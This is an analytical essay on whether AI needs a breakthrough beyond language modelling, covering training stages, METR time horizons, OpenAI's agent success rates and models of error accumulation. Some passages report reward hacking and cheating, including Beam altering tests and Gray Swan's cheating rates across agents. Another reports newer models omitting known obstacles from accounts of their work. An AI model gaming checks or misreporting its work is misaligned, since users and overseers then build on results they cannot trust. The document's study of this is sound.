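# Does AI need another breakthrough beyond language modelling, and can one be forecast?

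## What would count as a breakthrough beyond language modelling?

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people increasingly use them for long tasks, above all writing software. Some researchers expect that with more computation and further training, language models will program reliably and eventually do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Others think the approach is limited and that AI needs another technique as important as deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers, dominant since the early 2010s) or the transformer (the 2017 network design behind almost every current language model). They often conclude that general intelligence must be far away because nobody has the missing technique yet.

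Whether that conclusion follows depends on how big an advance the missing technique would have to be, which is hard to discuss without knowing what goes into a current system.

### How developers build a current system

Training begins with text prediction, or pre-training, which gives the model most of its knowledge. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 0.11 if it was nine tenths. The training program then adjusts the network's billions of parameters to lower the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published its whole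 recipe in *K2-Horizon* (2026), pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

Leading developers now follow this with a stage called mid-training. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that these developers have published little about it. The K2 Team used this stage to train its model on the same prediction task with another 1.9 trillion tokens, which were more carefully chosen and included long documents and records of AI agents at work.

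A model with only this training continues a text but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. So developers train it on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used the method in InstructGPT and brought it to the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Developers still need a method like this because no simple program can check whether an answer is helpful or safe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes scoring such qualities partly with reward models calibrated to human judgments.

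Developers don't need a human judge when a program can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. Reflection gives its model Beam a repository (the collected code of a project), a description of the change wanted, and an isolated computer to work on. The tests that decide the reward must fail on the original code and pass after the correct change. In the common form of this method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. If two attempts out of eight pass, each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reflection therefore discarded tasks that were too easy or too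 hard, along with faulty ones, and kept nearly one million out of several million.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes this as the major new stage of that year and says it took over much of the computation labs had meant for pre-training. For Beam, it became the larger stage. Reflection pre-trained the model in under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs (the chips that do the training), then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 of the same chips, using roughly 1.7 times as much GPU time. The K2 Team still used most of its computation for text prediction.

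Models trained on checkable tasks learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. According to Karpathy, nobody could have written good demonstrations of this because nobody knew what useful reasoning looks like for a language model, and models learned it through optimisation against the rewards. Developers can now also adjust how many tokens a model uses to think about a problem.

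The last ingredient is ordinary software that puts the model in a loop. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Coding agents work this way. In Beam's reinforcement learning, the median attempt at a task lasted about 12 minutes, and about 2% of attempts ran for more than an hour.

### Have today's agents already left language modelling?

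The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the paradigm has already changed. Leaked source code showed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has at its centre a 3,167-line file of ordinary program code with 486 branch points. Marcus therefore classes it as neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A reader commented that companies had surrounded their models with such code almost from the start, citing OpenAI's use of simple string matching to screen GPT-3's output. The objection has some force, because if hand-written code around a model is enough to make a product neurosymbolic, it is hard to name a date when any commercial product was purely a language model.

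Other people say the training has changed. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten said that current AIs "are no longer LLMs", and another noted that models have for some time learned by means other than imitating text. A third thought this was irrelevant because neither kind of training, however much of it is done, amounts to continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

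Mechanically, however, current models still predict the next token, even though doing this well has forced them to build complex internal representations, as the news site Transformer observes in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka calls pre-training "still the required foundation for everything". K2-Horizon and Beam are both transformers.

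This is mostly a disagreement about which part of the system "language modelling" refers to. If it means a transformer that produces one token after another, nobody has moved beyond it. If it means training by text prediction, most of Beam's GPU time went to something else. A sceptic who said in 2022 that text prediction alone would never produce a good programmer could now count reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as the missing breakthrough. One who had the transformer in mind would still be waiting for a breakthrough, so the same coding agent isn't evidence for either sceptic until they say which meaning they intended.

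### Sizing a breakthrough

A breakthrough here means a new technique that makes possible something that more of the old technique could not practically achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests judging a breakthrough's size by placing AI methods on an evolutionary tree and seeing how far back the new method and today's language models share a common ancestor.

A new training stage branches off very late. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks kept the transformer and kept pre-training, and added something after them.

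A replacement for the language model or the transformer would keep deep learning but branch off from the field's path around 2017. The usual example is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), proposed by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. A JEPA system compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that omits irrelevant detail, and makes its predictions at that level instead of predicting the next word as a language model does. The 2017 branch point is a little imprecise because it combines the transformer with its use for language modelling. A JEPA system can contain a transformer, and a network with a different design could still learn by predicting text.

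A replacement for deep learning would branch off from current AI research around 2010 or earlier. Marcus's programme is the nearest well-known example, though it would keep neural networks as one component and add explicit knowledge, reasoning and a model of the world. He regards Claude Code's neurosymbolic design as only the starting point. Astral Codex Ten expresses doubt that the branch lies so far back, because the human brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent.

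Distance along the tree is a poor guide to effect. Karpathy attributes most of the capability progress of 2025 to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which is about as late a branch as there could be. Developers measure effect by asking how much computation the old method would have needed to match the new one. Reflection fits a curve to its existing recipe,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is computation, L is the loss, b is negative, and c is the loss that the curve approaches but never reaches. If a changed recipe reaches loss L with computation C, its compute efficiency is

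CE = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b).

With invented values of a = 0.1, b = −0.1 and c = 0.5, and the present training run as one unit of computation, the old recipe reaches a loss of 0.60. A new recipe that reaches 0.59 with the same computation has a CE of about 2.9, which is good but ordinary progress. (Reflection treats any change above 5% as real.) A recipe that reaches 0.55 has a CE of about 1,000, and nobody could afford to reach that loss with the old recipe. A recipe that reaches 0.50 has no finite CE, because on the fitted curve no amount of computation would get the old recipe to that loss.

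The definition of a breakthrough covers the last two cases, and the formula makes the difference between them precise. But the floor c may be wrong, because it comes from fitting a curve to past training runs. The loss also measures text prediction, which is not the same as general intelligence or usefulness, a complaint made in the essay *A Bear Case* about scaling laws generally. To compare a language model with a system like JEPA, which does not predict text, one would have to measure both on a shared task.

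### General intelligence and reliable programming

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this standard into ten abilities worth 10% each and measures them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so under his definition no list of skills a system already has could establish its intelligence.

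Whether a system counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. One claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that only definitions based on task performance supported it. The scoring was one author's own, but later events have followed the same pattern. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games, the same Astra model scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one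 move to the next and 62.7% under the standard rules, which removed that reasoning after every move.

To judge whether AI needs another breakthrough, it is useful to define AGI strictly, as the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including learning new work. AI may already meet looser definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general although not very capable. Musser contrasts them with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

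AI could become reliable at programming without being general in the demanding sense. Tests can show at once whether code works, so programming suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Karpathy expects abilities to "spike" near such checkable domains and be weaker elsewhere. GPT-5's results in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests fit this pattern, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. A coding agent given a clear description and a good set of tests can often finish the job without remembering anything from last month. Reliable programming is harder to separate from generality when a team maintains software for years, because much of that work is finding out what users want and learning a large codebase. Tests are also imperfect, and Reflection warns that a model may alter them or hard-code the expected outputs. Reflection had to keep revising its rules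 as Beam found new exploits.

It is easier to imagine a general system that cannot program reliably, since most well-educated adults cannot program at all. Even a very capable general system might write faulty software. *Let's talk about LLMs* revives the software engineer Fred Brooks's old prediction that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in reliability within a decade. Brooks argued that much of the difficulty is inherent in software and would remain with any tool.

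### The argument in steps

The case for a distant or a datable breakthrough comes down to this:

1. Present systems are unreliable.
2. More of the same (computation, data, training of the existing kinds) will not cure this.
3. So AI needs a breakthrough of a certain size.
4. Breakthroughs of that size arrive at some rate.
5. Investment changes the rate.
6. Hence a date, or rather a spread of probability over dates.

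This version is about programming. For general intelligence, step 1 becomes the claim that present systems lack some necessary ability, and the other steps stay the same. Any step could be true in one version and false in the other.

If step 1 is false, the programming version of the argument fails, but the version about general intelligence does not, because it can rest on a different defect. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that scores on one coding benchmark rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026, so a sceptic has to point to something other than average scores, such as long tasks or failures that the system does not report.

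The argument depends mostly on step 2. LeCun asserts it for human-level AI. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever makes the related point that the field has moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research. *A Bear Case* predicts that reinforcement learning will not generalise meaningfully beyond domains where checking is easy. Beam's results are weak evidence against that prediction, because its score on a web-browsing benchmark rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search or browsing tasks. But that benchmark's questions also have checkable answers, so the gain only shows transfer from one checkable domain to another. If step 2 is false, the date of the next breakthrough hardly matters, and the sensible forecast extends present trends.

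Step 3 can fail even if scaling falls short. Many small improvements might together solve the problem, or better software around the model might catch its errors. If Brooks was right, there may be no complete solution, and even a breakthrough would make programming only somewhat more reliable.

Astral Codex Ten criticizes popular versions of the argument for skipping step 4 and going directly from "AI needs a new paradigm" to "AGI is far away". That conclusion doesn't follow without an estimate of how often breakthroughs happen, and the expected wait also depends on how large a breakthrough is needed. The blog's rule of thumb gives about nine more years for an advance like the transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning. If past breakthroughs are too few or too different from one another to have a meaningful rate, then neither "soon" nor "far away" is supported.

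If step 5 fails, the historical rate needs no adjustment. Investment might do little to raise it because ideas get harder to find, or because the money goes into scaling. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the leading labs won't pursue new paradigms while scaling still works, but will try many at once if it stops working. If that is right, step 5 is not independent of step 2, since the search for new paradigms would speed up when language models stalled.

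Even if the earlier steps hold, step 6 has two problems. First, a new technique takes time to become a working product. About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which the labs have now done. Second, a breakthrough rate includes every advance of a given size, whatever its use, while the argument depends on one that fixes a particular defect. The next advance as large as the transformer might not fix that defect.

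## How reliably can AI systems program today?

The argument starts from the claim that present AI systems program unreliably. Several groups have measured this, and their results differ by a factor of about 100. The best models can handle programming tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours by one measure, but only 16 minutes by another. Both figures may be right, because they are based on different tasks and different standards of success.

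### How METR estimates a time horizon

The 27-hour figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. An agent that can do a task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

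To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For tasks with no successful human attempt, METR uses an expert's estimate.

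The model then tries each task, typically six to eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. METR (2026) set out the formula in a March review of its own method. Slightly rearranged, the chance p that a model completes a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best fit each model's results. Solving for t gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability:

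t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 0.5 the horizon is h. At p = 0.8 it is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which depends heavily on the slope β. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only 71 minutes if β is 0.6.

Gary Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a 50% standard doesn't address reliability. If β is 1 in the formula, the model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have risen in much the same way.

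A model can still be consistent on individual tasks near its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful than a 50% chance of success on every task if the user has some way to know in advance which tasks the model will reliably pass or fail.

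### What METR found in November 2026

Time horizons have risen very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

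METR then added much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on the new tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

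Models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Accounting for people's failed attempts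 raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR's March review found similar problems. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's results strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. In the original data, the model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve shallower, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% one.

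These estimates were also based on few long tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of the 228 were 8 hours or longer.

Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on those 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, but not the progress of 2026, because the best models had long since passed 30 minutes.

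A more serious worry is that METR's tasks are unlike most programming work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people. METR has acknowledged much of the first point from the start. A program scores the tasks, so they need clear success criteria. They involve no other people or agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The human testers also start each task without knowing the project, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the project might do it far faster. The agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

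The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models ordinary tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

### What OpenAI's researchers get from their agents

OpenAI has larger-scale evidence about real work, because it tracks what happens when its own researchers hand tasks to coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on November 18, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%. (The hours are again the time a person would need.)

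Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write inference code, the software that runs a finished model. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives two more of OpenAI's figures, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

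These numbers are less reliable than METR's, because OpenAI neither timed people on the tasks nor prepared a test for each one. OpenAI said in an earlier edition from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that an AI agent had classified the outcomes. It sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

Leaving out the unclear results could matter. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 46 tasks, clearly fail at 54, and have unclear results on another 25. The published rate is 46%. The true rate would be 37% if all the unclear results were failures and 57% if they were all successes.

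The September edition also reported that researchers had stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same document, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with the frequent interventions only because the definition includes human direction.

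Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that some of the improvement between March and October may come from a change in what researchers delegate. Suppose that agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks in both months. If researchers delegate one monitoring task for every nine coding tasks, the overall success rate is 30%. If they later delegate equal numbers of each, it is 52%, even though the agents have not improved at either task.

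It is hard to tell whether changes in the mix of tasks made progress at OpenAI look faster or slower than it was. The September edition recorded notable growth between January and August in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest known success rates, which would make progress look faster. But researchers also handed over higher-level tasks more often, which would make it look slower. My guess is that the agents did improve a lot, since the mix would have to change drastically to double the success rate by itself.

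 With the rates in the example, getting from 25% to 46% would mean going from nothing but inference code to about two-fifths monitoring.

### Naam's 16 minutes

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses this kind of data to argue that METR's graph and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about real work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon.

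Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the raw data would give, to allow for researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the tools the agents used. Even so, extrapolating from benchmark scores gives 80% horizons of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR's caveat about newcomers explains part of the 33-fold gap. Naam says that the difference between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the particular field could be as much as tenfold, and that METR knew this. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about 3 unexplained.

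As a rough check, the table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's published rates. It treats tasks in the two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the bands' geometric midpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

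The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since this calculation makes no adjustments and extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. In the last two rows, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, not far behind METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

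The agents with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes still finished about a third of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. Their horizon is short because they also failed a fair number of short tasks. This is what one would expect if success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. In the extreme case, an agent that completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks at every length would have no 80% horizon, even though it finished some long tasks.

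OpenAI's researchers still value the agents. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. But some complained of "AI slop" that needed close review before they could build on it. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having if its failures are easy to find.

### Consistency, honesty and cheating

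A success rate doesn't measure how easy an agent's failures are to find. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) addresses this by borrowing from safety engineering and dividing reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded instruction or a faulty tool. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its real chance of success, and safety concerns how much damage its failures do.

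Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose both score 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task, so it completes a given task five times in a row only about 3% of the time. A company could give the first agent the half it always solves without checking its work, but would have to check everything the second agent did.

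The Princeton group tested 14 models on two benchmarks, GAIA (questions for a general assistant that can use tools) and τ-bench (simulated customer service). It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Neither benchmark is mainly about programming, and the first version of the study, from February 2026, predates today's best models. The study is therefore better evidence that reliability can lag behind capability than of how large the gap is now.

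An agent's successes are harder to trust if it cheats on tests, as Beam did during training. METR has people review suspicious runs and rescore them, but most users can't do that. The security startup Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates depend on the scenarios and may not hold for ordinary work, but such a wide spread suggests that language models don't have to cheat often.

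Even models that rarely cheat may not report candidly on their work, though. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as the older model. A typical obstacle, such as a missing file, is a small problem for the user if the agent mentions that it worked around it, but if the agent doesn't, the user may build on the result for weeks.

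### Very large projects

Most of these measurements cover single tasks, but software teams mostly extend existing code, and an awkward design choice can make every later change harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by making agents extend their own earlier code as the requirements change. The code tended to become more bloated and worse structured as the work went on. An agent can therefore pass its current tests while making its code less likely to pass later ones, which neither METR's horizons nor OpenAI's success rates would detect.

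Yet agents have also completed some very large projects. Jarred Sumner describes one in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported it to another language, Rust, in 11 days. That is nearly 50,000 lines of the original per day, far more than anyone could read carefully.

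GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

Both projects would have taken human programmers far longer than 27 hours. But a rewrite is unusually well suited to coding agents, because the old program already defines most of what the new one should do. Engineers can run the two programs and compare the results, split the work into thousands of pieces, and retry the ones that fail. METR wouldn't count work that divides so easily as one long task. Both projects were also published as successes, and companies have less reason to write about rewrites they abandoned. The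 projects therefore show what agents can do with good checks and an engineer in charge, but not how often such projects succeed.

### From 27 hours to 16 minutes

The rough calculation from OpenAI's rates splits the hundredfold gap into two parts. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% on OpenAI's tasks reduces the figure by another factor of 8.

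The factor of 12 comes mostly from differences between the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, and its human times are for people new to the project. OpenAI's researchers make requests in the middle of their work, sometimes vaguely, and the human time may be for someone who knows the code well. This part of the gap needn't reflect any defect in the models, since a new human contractor would also do worse on a vague request than on a precise one.

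The factor of 8 is closer to what people usually call unreliability. It means that agents that can often do a two-hour task still can't be trusted with many 20-minute ones. If the 80% horizon really hasn't changed while the 50% horizon has more than doubled, researchers can give agents bigger jobs than in March but have to check the small ones almost as much as they did then.

Step 1 of the argument therefore holds for an unsupervised agent given a miscellaneous request. It is much weaker where tests or an older program can catch mistakes, because a failed attempt then wastes little more than the computation it used. A large part of professional programming falls between these cases, with tests that catch many mistakes but not all.

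## Does reliable programming need a new kind of technique?

An agent that fails too many short tasks might only need more of the same training, but Gary Marcus doubts this. He calls reliability the key problem with generative AI. In his essay on Claude Code, he describes language models as too probabilistic and too erratic, and credits the product's success to conventional software instead of scaling.

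The strongest case for a new kind of technique rests on four claims: errors accumulate over long tasks, models do not learn a codebase the way an employee does, tests miss what the user meant, and models fail on unfamiliar designs. The first is the easiest to quantify.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task. If errors are independent, the agent finishes with probability p^n. With p = 0.99 and 70 steps, that is 0.99^70, or about 0.49, so an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step fails about half of all 70-step tasks. Yann LeCun made an argument of this kind in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.)

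Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the same formula more optimistically. The number of steps H that an agent can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

From one row to the next, accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, which would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, yet the agent can handle tasks ten times as long. Because errors accumulate, each step must be very accurate, but the formula gives no reason to think that language models cannot reach that accuracy.

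Sinha and colleagues also tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

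Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula does not allow for. Models made more mistakes when the history contained their earlier mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted there, the lower accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models were just as vulnerable. But Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

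This result partly supports sceptics, since bigger models alone did not solve the problem. But a training stage that developers had already adopted by 2025 did solve it, so the result doesn't suggest that they need another one now. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in every 10,000 steps. However, adding numbers involves no design decisions, and a three-line program would do it without errors.

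### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, using minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate: for every minute a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, provided it has not failed already. Its success rate then halves with each additional 50% horizon, as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is

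t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

This gives a horizon of 32% of h at 80% success and 1.45% of h at 99%. The best public models have a 50% horizon of 27 hours, so their horizons would be about 8.7 hours at 80% and 24 minutes at 99%. If all horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's 50% horizons do, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months. On this model, high reliability comes later than 50% reliability but doesn't need a new technique.

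Measured horizons shrink faster than Ord's formula predicts as the required success rate rises. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

Noise may explain some of the difference. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks in the most important range of task lengths, so one or two extra successes could lengthen the 50% horizon considerably. METR (2026) acknowledges that the model's true 50% horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. But even 3.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 68 minutes.

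Another possibility is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, so that an agent that gets through the beginning is likely to finish. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where S is the success rate at length t, λ sets the overall scale, and the hazard falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. They persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the constant-hazard model was probably wrong. With k = 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a 99% horizon of about 84 seconds instead of 24 minutes. Ord warns against relying on any such figure, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer than the Weibull does.

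The gap can also arise without any change in the hazard if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon is then about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. With a single half-life and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be almost an hour. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones account for nearly all the successes beyond a few hours. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture like this can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth.

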